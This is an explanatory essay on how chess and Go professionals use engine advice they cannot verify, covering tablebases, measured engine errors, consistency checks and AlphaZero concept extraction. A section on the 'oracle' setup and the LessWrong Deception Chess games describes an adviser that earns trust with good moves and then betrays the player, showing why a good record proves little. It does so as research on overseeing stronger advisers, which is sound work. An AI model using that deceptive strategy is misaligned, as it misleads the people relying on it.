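A tablebase stores exact results rather than estimates. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how to build one by working backwards from the end of the game. The program lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and marks the checkmates as lost for the player to move. It then marks a position as won if any move leads to a lost position, and as lost if every move leads to a won position for the opponent. It repeats these two steps, recording how far each position is from the end, until it finds no new wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws.

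A second program can check the finished table one position at a time. Each win must have a move to a loss closer to the end, and every move from a loss must lead to a win closer to the end. Each draw must have a move to another draw and none to a loss. If every entry passes, the whole table is correct, and nobody has to understand why a particular move wins.

*7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, announced that free tables now cover every position with up to seven pieces, including the kings, and that anyone can consult them on Lichess. Most of a game is played with far more pieces, but even the early tables, which covered only four or five, showed that experts had been wrong about endings they had studied for generations.

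In 1851 the chess writers Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which a king and knight seemed to hold out against a king and two bishops. For more than a century, authorities agreed that the bishops could not win if the defender reached such a position. *A Prophecy Fulfilled* (1983), in the endgame magazine *EG*, reports that the computer scientist Ken Thompson analyzed the ending with his chess machine Belle and found that the bishops win from Kling and Horwitz's position and from every other, apart from a few quick draws. The longest win takes 66 moves.

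The magazine's editor, John Roycroft, had come close to the answer. In 1972 he showed that the bishops can drive the defender out of Kling and Horwitz's position, but he thought the defender could probably set it up again in another corner. Belle's analysis showed the defender trying to do this and repeatedly failing. This stage takes about 23 moves. Roycroft could not find it in any book and described it as having "excruciating slowness and mystery". He warned readers not to trust computers blindly in unexplored territory, but found this demonstration convincing.

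Thompson had earlier built a table for queen against rook, an ending that books called a win for the queen. ChessBase, a chess software company, reports that the table has 1.9 million positions and that the longest win takes 61 moves. That figure must count both players' moves, so the side with the queen makes about 31 of them. In 1978 Walter Browne, one of the strongest American grandmasters, tried to win this ending against Belle, which could look up the defense that held out longest.

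Browne had fifty moves, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. DavidMMIX writes in *Browne v Belle* that the first game stopped after 45 moves, when Browne conceded the draw. He then prepared for a second attempt and won, capturing the rook on move 50, according to *Mark Rubery Chess*. In the last 16 moves he repeatedly used zugzwang, putting the opponent in a position where any move makes things worse.

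Browne knew before he started that the position was won, and the table was proof. But he still didn't know the winning moves, though a perfect player would have needed at most about 31. In a column, Rubery gives another position from this ending, with checkmate in 19 moves against the best defense, and asks how many players would be confident of winning it. An exact result can therefore be as poor a guide to a human game as an engine's estimate.

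Experts also misjudged single moves in these endings. In a game between Leonid Shamkovich and Heinz Wirthensohn, White had a queen and pawn against a queen. Shamkovich and the grandmaster Pal Benko both gave White's 82nd move, a queen move, an exclamation mark, the sign for an excellent move. A writer who annotated the game for ChessBase had Belle analyze the ending. The notes show that the queen move threw away the win and that any of three simple king moves would have kept it.

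### How often Leela disagrees with the tables

Tablebases also let researchers measure an engine's mistakes exactly. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every position in nine endings with three or four pieces where the player to move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They used a strong network from 2021 and limited the search to 1,600 positions per move, far fewer than Leela searches in serious play.

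Haque's master's thesis (2021) gives fuller results and adds a sample of about 830,000 five-piece positions in which a queen and rook face a queen.

| Search per move | Mistakes with four pieces (20.6 million positions) | Mistake rate | Mistake rate with five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47,581 | 1 in 430 | 1 in 54 |
| 400 | 714 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 800 | 249 | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 1,900 |
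| 1,600 | 89 | 1 in 230,000 | 1 in 3,600 |

In three-piece endings, 400 simulations were enough for perfect play. Both training and search made a large difference. A network from the start of training, also using 400 simulations, made more than 170,000 mistakes in the four-piece endings.

The rate was over sixty times higher with five pieces than with four at the longest search. We can't infer the rate with twenty pieces from this, because Haque chose the five-piece ending partly for its difficulty, and positions in real games are not a random sample of all legal ones. The rate can also be low on average but much higher for some kinds of position. With a queen against a rook, Leela's network without search erred in 0.15% of won positions but 2% of drawn ones. Draws are rare in that ending, and the network generally did worse on kinds of position with few examples.

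Two of Haque's cases show how far an evaluation can be from the truth. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In one four-piece ending, its network gave 0.91 to a move that only draws, and the search settled on a winning move only after about 12,000 simulations. In a five-piece position, Leela chose a winning move for the first 36 simulations, then preferred drawing moves until about 80,000. Someone who stopped the search at 50,000 and trusted its choice because it had long been stable would have picked a move that only draws.

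### Finding contradictions

People can find some errors in an engine's evaluations without knowing the true value of any position, by checking whether the evaluations are consistent with each other. If a chess position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating the board doesn't change the position's true value, so an engine that gives the rotated position a different value must be wrong about at least one of the two. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used rules like this to look for errors in Leela.

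Leela used 400 search steps per position, and its evaluations are again on the scale from −1 to 1. A difference of 0.1 is five percentage points of expected score, and a difference of 0.5 is 25.

| What should not change the value | Positions | Differed by more than 0.1 | Differed by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotating or reflecting a board without pawns | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| playing the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
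| playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| swapping the two sides' positions | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

The rotation figures look worst partly because the researchers used randomly generated positions, which were unlike those in real games, and counted the largest difference among several versions of each. The other three tests used positions from a database of real games. Small differences after a recommended move are normal, since the game is one move closer to its end.

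The large differences are real errors. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, the estimate dropped to zero, because the move allowed White to force checkmate. A club player could have found this contradiction without understanding the position, by making the recommended move and looking at the new estimate.

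More search reduced the contradictions, but slowly. Eight times as much search cut them by a factor of 3 to 6.6, so halving them takes roughly two to four times the search. Fluri and colleagues also wrote a program that altered positions step by step to increase the disagreement. With 1,600 search steps, it found up to nine times as many severe contradictions as random sampling. Stockfish was consistent in most positions but also failed every type of test at least occasionally.

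A contradiction does not show which of the two evaluations is wrong, and an engine can be consistent but mistaken. If it wrongly rates a fortress as winning, it may make the same mistake when the colors are swapped. A tablebase avoids this problem because its entries must agree with one another at every position through to checkmate, while a test of an engine can sample only a few of the positions it might face.

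## How do professionals use advice they cannot check?

Professionals copy some of an engine's moves, use its evaluations to find their own mistakes, and try to build an understanding they can also apply to positions they have never studied. They can copy a move or accept an evaluation without knowing the reason for it. Understanding takes years to build and is much harder to measure.

### Training with KataGo

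KataGo marks its preferred next move with a blue spot, and Shin Jin-seo rearranges the stones around the spot to work out why the move is good. "I constantly think about why AI chose a move," he told Michelle Kim for a 2026 MIT Technology Review article, reprinted in Griffin (2026) as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. Shin compares preparing for a match to an ascetic practice. According to 羊城晚报, he spends more than ten hours a day with engines, while other professionals spend several.

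Kim Chae-young, one of the strongest female players, learned Go from her father, who was also a professional. When engines arrived, she had to start again because the intuition she had built over the years "turned out to be wrong". Her screen shows each move's estimated chance of winning, but not the reasons behind it. She told the magazine that she learns from the engine mostly by developing a new gut feeling, and less by thinking each move through.

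Professionals also play practice games against engines, usually with a handicap. Lee Sedol has not played an engine on even terms since he retired in 2019, according to Kim, in *Can't stop AI in Go*. He lost even with a two-stone handicap, and barely won when the engine had 20 seconds and he had unlimited time. The Korean newspaper Financial News reports that players used to rest or look through old game records on the evening before a game, but now practice with engines until shortly before they play.

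### Moves to copy

Copying the engine's moves works best in the opening, where the same positions recur. Before a tournament game, a chess grandmaster usually knows who the opponent will be and which openings they play. The grandmaster, often with paid helpers, runs an engine on the critical positions, saves the best lines in a file and memorizes them. The rules forbid any help during the game, so the player can use only the lines they remember.

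A player needs just one move of their own in each position but has to be ready for every sensible reply, so the number of lines quickly exceeds what they can memorize. If the opponent has two sensible replies each time, a file 10 moves deep contains 2¹⁰, or 1,024, lines, and one 15 moves deep contains 32,768. If most replies are forced and there are 1.2 on average, 15 moves produce about 15 lines. Players who want to prepare deeply therefore have good reason to choose openings with many forced replies, as Shin did with the flying knife in his second game against KataGo.

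A memorized line also stops being useful when the opponent leaves it. If the opponent's move isn't in the player's engine-prepared file, the player can guess that it is slightly bad, but the file doesn't show how to punish it. An opponent may play such a move on purpose, accepting a slightly worse position by the engine's evaluation so that both players have to think for themselves. KataGo's third move in its first game against Shin had the same effect, though it wasn't chosen for that purpose. Shin said afterwards that everything he had prepared was gone within two moves and that he had felt like asking to start again.

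A grandmaster preparing for a human opponent may pass over the engine's first choice for a move it rates slightly lower, if that move is more likely to draw a mistake. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) says that one of the most important skills in top-level chess is steering opponents into positions where they can easily go wrong, even if the engine rates those positions as level, such as the one in which Kasparov resigned.

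### Verdicts to trust

After a game, players go through the moves with an engine and look for places where the evaluation dropped. A large drop usually marks a mistake. Even if the player doesn't yet understand the mistake, it helps to know which of a hundred moves to study. Small drops are less reliable, since a longer search may reverse them. A drop may also depend on a long, precise refutation that no human opponent would have found.

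Verdicts also helped Kim Chae-young judge the top male players. She used to be unable to tell how strong they were, and they "felt invincible". When she went over their games with an engine, she saw that they made mistakes and that their moves weren't always brilliant, which she says "broke the psychological barrier". She could learn that from the evaluations alone, even where she could not have found the better moves herself.

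Players differ in how much further they take a review. A strong amateur, commenting on an essay by Karlsson, argues that beginners and casual players, who look for drops in the engine's evaluation and copy the suggested moves, are a poor guide to how experts use engines. The commenter recommends watching Michael Redmond's online analysis. Redmond, a professional who at first took AlphaGo's move 37 for a mistake, explores the variations that follow an engine's suggestion and relates them to similar positions he has played.

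A professional can check some of the advice by exploring variations. Redmond may not see why a move is good, but he can try the natural replies and follow each one until it reaches a position he can judge himself. If they all lead to positions he thinks are bad for the opponent, he has a reason for the move that doesn't depend on the engine's evaluation. This works less well for moves whose benefits appear only 50 or 100 moves later.

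### Understanding three moves in ten

Lee estimated in a public talk in September 2026 that a player who understands about three out of ten engine moves can rank among the top professionals. The estimate was casual, and he didn't explain what counts as understanding a move. Still, it suggests that even the best players follow engines mostly without understanding them. Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University in Seoul, told MIT Technology Review that top players can imitate the moves but haven't yet worked out the general principles behind them.

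Lee also thinks that this is changing. He said in the same talk that, after several years of study, players understand engines much better and have begun to play a distinctly human kind of Go again. He had sounded gloomier nine days earlier, when he told Financial News that he had learned Go as an art without right answers and that players now study from an answer sheet. In The Blue Roof's *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, he says that the game "is mostly about how closely you study AI". The two views can both be true if players copy engines first and only later know enough to depart from them.

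One way to test whether a player understands a move is to change the position. A player who has only memorized the move will keep playing it even when a change to a nearby stone makes it bad, while a player who understands it will stop, and will also find it in unfamiliar positions where it works.

In 2020, Miller and colleagues noted that top chess players seemed to be pushing their rook's pawns more often, as AlphaZero did, though they called the evidence anecdotal. Most of the positions in AlphaZero's games will never come up again, so players who adopted the idea must have applied it to new ones. They may sometimes have applied it where it didn't belong, and finding out how often would require checking the individual games.

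### Has human play improved?

Two large studies found that Go professionals began to play better after superhuman engines appeared. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each position, an engine estimated the chance of winning after the professional's move and after the engine's top move. A smaller gap between the two estimates meant a better decision. If the professional's move gave a 48% chance of winning and the engine's gave 50%, the gap was two percentage points.

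Scientific American reports that the quality of Go players' decisions stayed fairly level for 66 years, then began to climb after AlphaGo's matches in 2016 and 2017. Players also started to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Moves that nobody had tried in a given position were on average worse than familiar ones before AlphaGo and better afterwards.

Go players may have improved partly by memorizing engine moves, which were new to human play and which engines naturally rate highly. According to Scientific American, memorization doesn't fully explain the improvement. Players may also have gained some understanding, but they could instead have copied general habits, such as invading corners early, without memorizing exact sequences.

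Choi and colleagues studied professional Go in the years around 2017, when strong engines became publicly available. They examined 749,190 opening moves, about 30 from each of some 25,000 games. After the engines came out, players made fewer and smaller errors, and their moves matched the engines' choices more often.

Both studies used an engine to grade the moves, which is a serious limitation. Players who have studied engine moves will score higher whether or not they understand the game better, and if the engine misjudges some moves, copying its mistakes will raise their scores too. The problem is probably small for most opening moves, because engines are most reliable in quiet positions with many plausible moves. But if the engine slightly overrates its own style, players who adopt that style will seem to improve by the same amount.

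A second difficulty is that the grades measure an engine's chance of winning rather than a person's. A small lead decides far more games between engines than between people, as the example of a five-point lead showed. On the same assumptions, an opening two points better would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 75% between engines, but only to about 54% between people.

TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with engines, goes further in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, arguing that the data of Shin and colleagues point to a minimal effect on human performance. This seems too strong as a description of how people play, since the quality of play stayed level for decades and changed just as engines arrived, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is more plausible as a description of how much stronger players became in practice.

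The timing may also be evidence of how players learned. According to the discussion under Karlsson's essay, Shin, Kim and Kim argue that Leela Zero, a free Go engine, helped players in a way that AlphaGo had not, because it showed the reasoning behind its moves. "Reasoning" here can only mean the lines the engine examined and how it rated them, so Kim Chae-young's complaint that her screen gives no explanations still applies. But a player with a free engine can try any alternative move and see what the engine would play next, whereas AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it chose.

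### Evidence from human results

Game results don't depend on an engine's evaluation, but they measure only relative strength. If all professionals improve equally, they will beat one another as often as before, and their ratings won't show the improvement. To detect it, researchers need some players to have had better access to engines than others, or they need an opponent whose strength never changes.

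Gaessler and Piezunka studied the effect of access to the first chess computers sold to the public, which reached different places at different times during the late 1970s and the 1980s. Players improved when they gained access, mainly because the computers substituted for human training partners, who were scarce. But the computers made different mistakes from people, so players who trained with them got less practice at exploiting human errors.

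This is better evidence that training with a machine makes people stronger, but it isn't evidence about advice that players can't check. The early computers helped by providing practice games. They were much weaker than masters, so a strong player could often see when the computer had gone wrong.

Go may have had a similar shortage of training partners. Nam told MIT Technology Review that the most competitive practice games took place in male circles that women found hard to enter, and that engines now give women a much better training environment. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. Kim Chae-young won the Korean league's postseason playoffs in 2024 as the only woman competing. These results came against human opponents, so how an engine rates moves can't explain them. But these are only two players,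 and both might have succeeded without engines.

In the forum thread where towforce quoted the article, the chess programmer Uri Blass observed that engines have not narrowed the gap between men and women in chess. He guessed that the opening might matter more in Go, or that chess openings have too many equally good moves for study to help as much. Towforce suggested that women in some Go-playing countries had been excluded from elite training, where students lived in their master's house. Neither offered data. Towforce's explanation fits the findings of Gaessler and Piezunka, since engines should help most where good human partners were hardest to find.

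An engine could also serve as the fixed opponent. If professionals played the same version of KataGo every few years, on the same hardware and with the same handicap, a rise in their scores would show that they had become stronger. Lee's loss and Shin's wins, all with two stones, are a crude version of this test, but their games differed in too many ways to compare. In chess, researchers could use tablebases to grade how people have played endings with seven or fewer pieces since 1950. The grades would be exact but would cover only a small part of the game.

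### Who gained the most?

Lee thinks engines have widened the gap between the top players and the rest. In a July 2026 lecture reported by the Seoul Shinmun, he said engines had not made players more equal, because the strongest players make better use of them. In September he compared the difference between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth, and said he would now need a handicap to play him.

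MIT Technology Review reports that engines narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker players by helping everyone perfect their openings. Choi and colleagues also found that less skilled professionals gained more from engines than stronger ones did, though young players gained more than older ones.

Lee's comparison with Shin is weak evidence about the gap among active players. Lee is much older and stopped competing in 2019, so he would probably have fallen behind even if engines did not exist. But his general claim may be right about the middle game. Choi and colleagues measured 30 moves, which a lower-ranked professional can memorize and play just as well as the champion. The middle game has too many positions to memorize, so if the champion understands three engine moves in ten and the other player understands one, the champion will gain more.

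Memory may favor the top players in the opening too. Blass argued that they probably remember more lines than weaker players for the same amount of study. Comparing how well both groups played after move 100, before and after 2017, would show whether the gap between them has widened in the part of the game where engine moves are hardest to copy.

### Have openings become more uniform?

Most of the evidence comes from what players say. Ke Jie told a Chinese news outlet in 2021 that he found it "very tiring and painful" to watch the same openings over and over. Many players told MIT Technology Review that the first 50 moves of a game often match the engine's suggestions. The commentator Park Jeong-sang said professionals no longer play some moves that used to be common sense.

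Shin and colleagues found more novelty in the same years, but they compared each game with earlier games, whereas Ke compared games from the same period with one another. When professionals replaced the old openings with the engines' new ones, their games became less like past games and could also become more like each other. Players may also follow a shared opening and depart from known sequences of moves soon afterwards.

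A direct measure of similarity would be the chance that two games picked at random from the same year use the same opening. If players divide equally among four openings, the chance is 25%. If 70% of them choose one opening and 10% choose each of the others, it is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52%. Agreement with the engine is only an indirect sign of similarity, because two players can each choose the engine's favorite in a third of their moves and still play quite different games.

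The players' accounts of the opening are probably right, since players in different countries describe the same change and have seen thousands of games. The change seems to matter less later in the game. MIT Technology Review reports that players have to rely on their own judgment in the middle game, where their styles still differ.

### When the adviser may be lying

An engine's mistakes can mislead a professional, but the engine isn't designed to make the professional lose. Miller and colleagues proposed a setup without that assurance, in which a player receives advice from a much stronger program without knowing whether it is designed to help the player or to make the player lose.

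Even an adviser who is probably hostile can be worth following. Suppose a prize is behind one of *N* doors and the adviser knows which. Guessing succeeds with probability 1/*N*, while following the advice succeeds whenever the adviser is friendly. With ten doors, the player should follow an adviser who has only a 20% chance of being friendly. A chess player can usually do better than guessing, so the adviser has to be more trustworthy, unless the player is losing so badly that any help is worth the risk.

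Very strong moves can look strange, and the hostile adviser could copy any argument the friendly adviser uses to defend such moves. The friendly adviser may therefore have to recommend a weaker move whose merits the player can see. The hostile adviser has to give enough good advice to earn trust, then recommend moves that look good but fail several moves later.

Members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version of this with human advisers. In the first game, which Zane (2023) describes in *Deception Chess*, a weak player faced a chess program with help from three stronger players, one honest and two lying. The advisers could not use engines, because they had to explain their moves in their own words. Everyone discussed the game in a chat during play.

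| | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, rated very roughly 850 | Max, new to chess |
| Advisers | up to roughly 1500–1600 | about 1900 on the site Chess.com |
| Opponent | a program of perhaps 1200–1300 | a program officially rated 1400, probably too high |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost on move 34 |
| Finding the liars | Alex put 70% on a liar being the honest one | Max correctly suspected both |

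Alex's expected score against that program without help was only about 9%, if the rating estimates are right. He said he could tell he was playing better than usual. He judged each suggested move more by the position it led to than by who had suggested it, and took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good.

The details of the game are less encouraging. On move 21, Zane, the honest adviser, recommended an active queen move. Aphyer, one of the liars, invented a worry that the queen might get trapped, and Alex chose a safer move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake. On move 30, Zane suggested a good pawn move that gave up material for a simpler winning position, and the others were too suspicious to accept it. Alex was already winning, so rejecting it did him little harm.

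Aphyer had planned to give mostly good advice and betray Alex later, but the program played so badly that the game was decided before he could. His plan shows why a record of good advice can be weak evidence of honesty. Suppose an adviser has a one-in-three chance of being honest, and a liar would give bad advice on one move in ten, chosen at random. After 20 good suggestions, the chance that the adviser is honest rises to 80%. If a liar would instead always wait until move 25 to give bad advice, the same 20 suggestions are no evidence, and the chance stays at one in three.

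In the second game, Max had trouble with chess notation and was running short of time. On move 22, Blake, one of the liars, urged him to capture a rook. The honest adviser called it a horrible blunder, but Max took the rook and lost his queen. By the end he was sure Blake was lying. He had not realized there were two liars, but once he learned this he picked out the other with 90% confidence.

Alex therefore won without finding the honest adviser, while Max lost even though he came to suspect the right people. Two games aren't enough to tell whether a wider gap in skill makes lies harder to resist, because the players, opponents and advisers all differed. Max was also confused about the notation, and might have lost even with honest help. Zane later wrote that he organized only those two games.

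Another LessWrong reader suggested a simpler experiment without any lying, in which a player receives moves from two engines and has to tell which is stronger. The reader wondered whether people would choose the weaker engine because it agreed with them more often. Professionals who accepted only the engine moves that looked right to them would have the same problem, and in 2017 they would have kept rejecting the early 3-3 invasion.

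## Can experts be taught what the engine knows?

Experts can probably learn some of what the engine knows. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero's network and showed examples of them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 25% of the puzzles before studying the examples and in 47% of new puzzles afterwards. But the study had no control group, and the players may have learned only what kind of answer to expect.

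### The human window

At a computing conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win with a queen against a rook while Ken Thompson's table supplied the defense. Walter Browne tried the same a year later. Masters can usually win this ending against any human opponent, but Berliner and Day failed repeatedly. They asked what the key ideas behind the defense were, but not even Thompson could tell them, because the table contained only about 4 million entries, with no ideas to explain them.

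This account comes from Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, whom van Emden and Vellino quote at length in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. Michie complained that "the program has no conceptual interface".

A person with a printed copy of the table could play the ending perfectly by looking up each position, but would never learn why a move was good. The opposite extreme is a program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line to the end. People can understand how that program works but can't carry it out themselves, because there are far too many lines to track.

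Other programs fall between the two. One might first search for a way to drive the enemy king to the edge of the board, and then for a way to finish the game from there. Each search is short, and its goal makes sense to a chess player. Michie's "human window" is the range of programs that people can both understand and carry out, and a program that plays perfectly can still be outside it.

Michie thought this mattered for supervision and gave the example of a steel mill. In the 1970s the Hoogovens company had a computer control its rollers and kept human operators to override it if something went wrong. The operators couldn't understand what the computer was doing. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was working well, and once they had learned to hold back, they failed to intervene when they should have. Chess and Go experts have made the same two mistakes with engines.

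AlphaZero stores its chess knowledge in a neural network rather than in a table or a set of readable rules. It learned from self-play alone, so it might have developed ideas that no chess player would recognize.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

It turned out to contain many familiar ones. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for them with linear probes. AlphaZero's network processes a position in 20 stages, or layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a formula that tries to work out some fact about the position from a weighted sum of those numbers:

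estimate = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*,

where the *z*'s are the activations and the *w*'s are weights that the researchers fit to examples. They leave the network itself unchanged.

One example is mobility, which is roughly how freely a side's pieces can move. The 2016 version of Stockfish has a handwritten formula for mobility, so the researchers could calculate it for 100,000 positions from human games and fit a probe to the scores. They then tested the probe on 30,000 other positions. If the probe does well, the layer contains information about mobility in an easily extracted form. The researchers also tried probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. These usually did much worse, so the trained network must have computed the information.

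They repeated this for the parts of Stockfish's evaluation and for 116 concepts of their own, at every layer and at many points in training. Some concepts were simple, such as whether a player is in check, while others required looking a move ahead, such as whether the opponent threatens checkmate.

Training lasted a million steps. For many concepts the probes did poorly until about step 32,000 and then improved quickly. In a separate analysis, McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from six of Stockfish's concepts. Material (the value of the pieces) and space began to matter after 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to have some effect after 8,000 and became important only from about 32,000. By 128,000 steps, the relative values that AlphaZero implicitly gave the pieces were close to those in beginners' books.

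Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion, who co-wrote the paper, studied games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He thought the version from step 16,000 had a crude grasp of material, and that by step 32,000 this grasp was solid. He thought the next version understood king safety better, and the one after that was better at telling which attacks would succeed. The order in which he saw these skills develop matches the order found by the probes well.

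A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The early layers contain information about imbalance, a Stockfish term concerning the mix of pieces each side has. But the researchers could not recover it from the last of the 20 layers, and it contributed almost nothing to predicting AlphaZero's evaluations, so the network probably made little direct use of it.

The probes were also more informative about the early layers than the late ones. Most probe scores stopped rising about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later layers are used either to choose the move or to compute something outside the researchers' list of concepts. The researchers also split the activations into recurring patterns without using human concepts, and most patterns in the later layers remain unexplained.

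In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar decline in another network, which plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the center with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper layers as drifting toward "alien representations". That is one possible explanation, but the deeper layers might also discard an assessment after using it to help choose a move.

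### Extracting an unfamiliar idea

A probe can find only concepts that someone has already defined. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that AlphaZero used and people lacked, so they compared the line its search preferred in each position with one it had rejected. They then looked for what was more present in the positions along the preferred line.

They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which they write as a vector *v*. Multiplying it by the activations *z* of a position gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. They looked for the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values such that

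*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*,

where *z*ₜ⁺ comes from the preferred line and *z*ₜ⁻ from the rejected one. Taken literally, a vector of zeros would satisfy this, so the preferred line has to be ahead by some minimum margin. Keeping the sum small leaves most of the entries at zero, which should strip out whatever is irrelevant to the choice.

Suppose a layer produced only three numbers per position. At the first step, the preferred line gives (5, 2, 1) and the rejected line gives (2, 2, 3), so the difference is (3, 0, −2). The smallest vector that puts the preferred line ahead by 1 is (⅓, 0, 0), which uses only the first number. If the difference at the next step is (−1, 0, −2), that vector no longer works. The smallest that works for both steps is (0, 0, −½), so the concept becomes whatever a low third number represents. Real layers have up to 16,384 numbers, and the researchers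 also compared the preferred line with rejected lines that branched off later, to narrow the possibilities further.

Some plans are good because they prevent something. For those plans, the researchers reversed the inequality, so the preferred line has less of the concept. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since it might have picked between them almost arbitrarily.

### Filtering the candidates

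This procedure finds a vector for nearly any choice AlphaZero makes, but many of the vectors are useless or describe things players already know. Schut and colleagues began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. AlphaZero was more likely to have learned the ideas behind those moves late in training.

They then tested whether each idea could be taught to another network. For each candidate, they collected "prototypes", other positions where the same vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained it on some of the prototypes and checked how often it then chose the final version's move in the rest. Students trained on the prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions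 from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

The novelty filter compared human games with AlphaZero's. The researchers ran positions from both through the network and extracted the main directions in which the activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector twice, once from the human directions and once from AlphaZero's, and kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's directions always reproduced more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the teaching test. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the teaching test and 17 or 18 would pass both.

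The filter shows that an idea is "novel" only in the sense that it fits AlphaZero's games better than a sample of grandmaster games, using AlphaZero's own network to analyze both. A grandmaster might already know the idea but rarely get to use it.

### The lesson for four grandmasters

Each grandmaster received three or four concepts, different ones for each player, with about four puzzles per concept. In the first phase they solved the puzzles without help. In the second they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers split the puzzles between the first and third phases at random. They never named or described the concepts, so the players had to work out from the examples what the puzzles had in common.

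| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

One of the puzzles shows the difficulty the players faced. The grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square near the center. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where a black pawn could chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour draws the pawn forward and weakens the squares around Black's king, though it seems only to give Black a free pawn move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and be better, whereas the same sacrifice would leave White losing if the pawn were still at home.

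Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but players usually sacrifice a queen for an immediate attack. Here White kept developing pieces instead. In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepared to push a pawn from in front of its own king, which a grandmaster called "not natural". The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four after it. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the puzzles share.

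The grandmasters liked the ideas, calling them "clever", and one described a solution as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". These comments suggest that they could follow AlphaZero's plans once they saw them. Finding such a plan unaided is harder, and only the third phase provides evidence on whether they could do it.

### How much of the improvement was learning?

All four players improved, but this would happen by luck one time in sixteen if each player were equally likely to get better or worse. Nearly half of the overall gain came from the first grandmaster.

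Schut and colleagues also counted results by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. That error looks too small, because those counts imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the gain would still be more than twice the error, but this treats the 13 concepts as independent when they come from only four people.

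Priming is a bigger problem than luck. By the third phase, the players had seen a dozen or more solutions, many of them quiet and counterintuitive. Suppose each puzzle has three plausible moves, and the most natural one is always wrong. A grandmaster who at first plays the natural move half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time will score 25%. If the grandmaster then learns to rule out the natural move and guesses between the other two, the score rises to 50%. That is about as much as the players really improved, but the grandmaster has not learned any particular concept.

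Schut and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of priming. They reply that players at this level routinely look for moves that aren't obvious, so a reminder should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That's reasonable, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. To measure it, the researchers could have used a control group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. They made this comparison for the student networks, but with only four champions available, they chose to try more concepts instead.

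An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is a good standard when only one plan works, but AlphaZero sometimes strongly prefers one of several moves that are about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points and compared the networks' replies in the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening. Two of the networks gave a knight move a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave nearly as much to a pawn move. Many experts think the two moves are equally good, but a grandmaster graded against one of these networks could lose a point for choosing the other move.

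AlphaZero's best move may also be a poor choice for a person. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned to play optimally rather than competitively, so a grandmaster who picked a move to trouble a tired opponent could lose a point for it.

The test doesn't show whether the players became stronger. Researchers would have to check whether the players still found such moves in their own games months later, and whether an engine other than AlphaZero rated those moves highly. The published result is, as Schut and colleagues call it, a proof of concept. It makes it plausible that people can learn from AlphaZero's network, but it doesn't establish how much anyone learned.

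### Explanations in words

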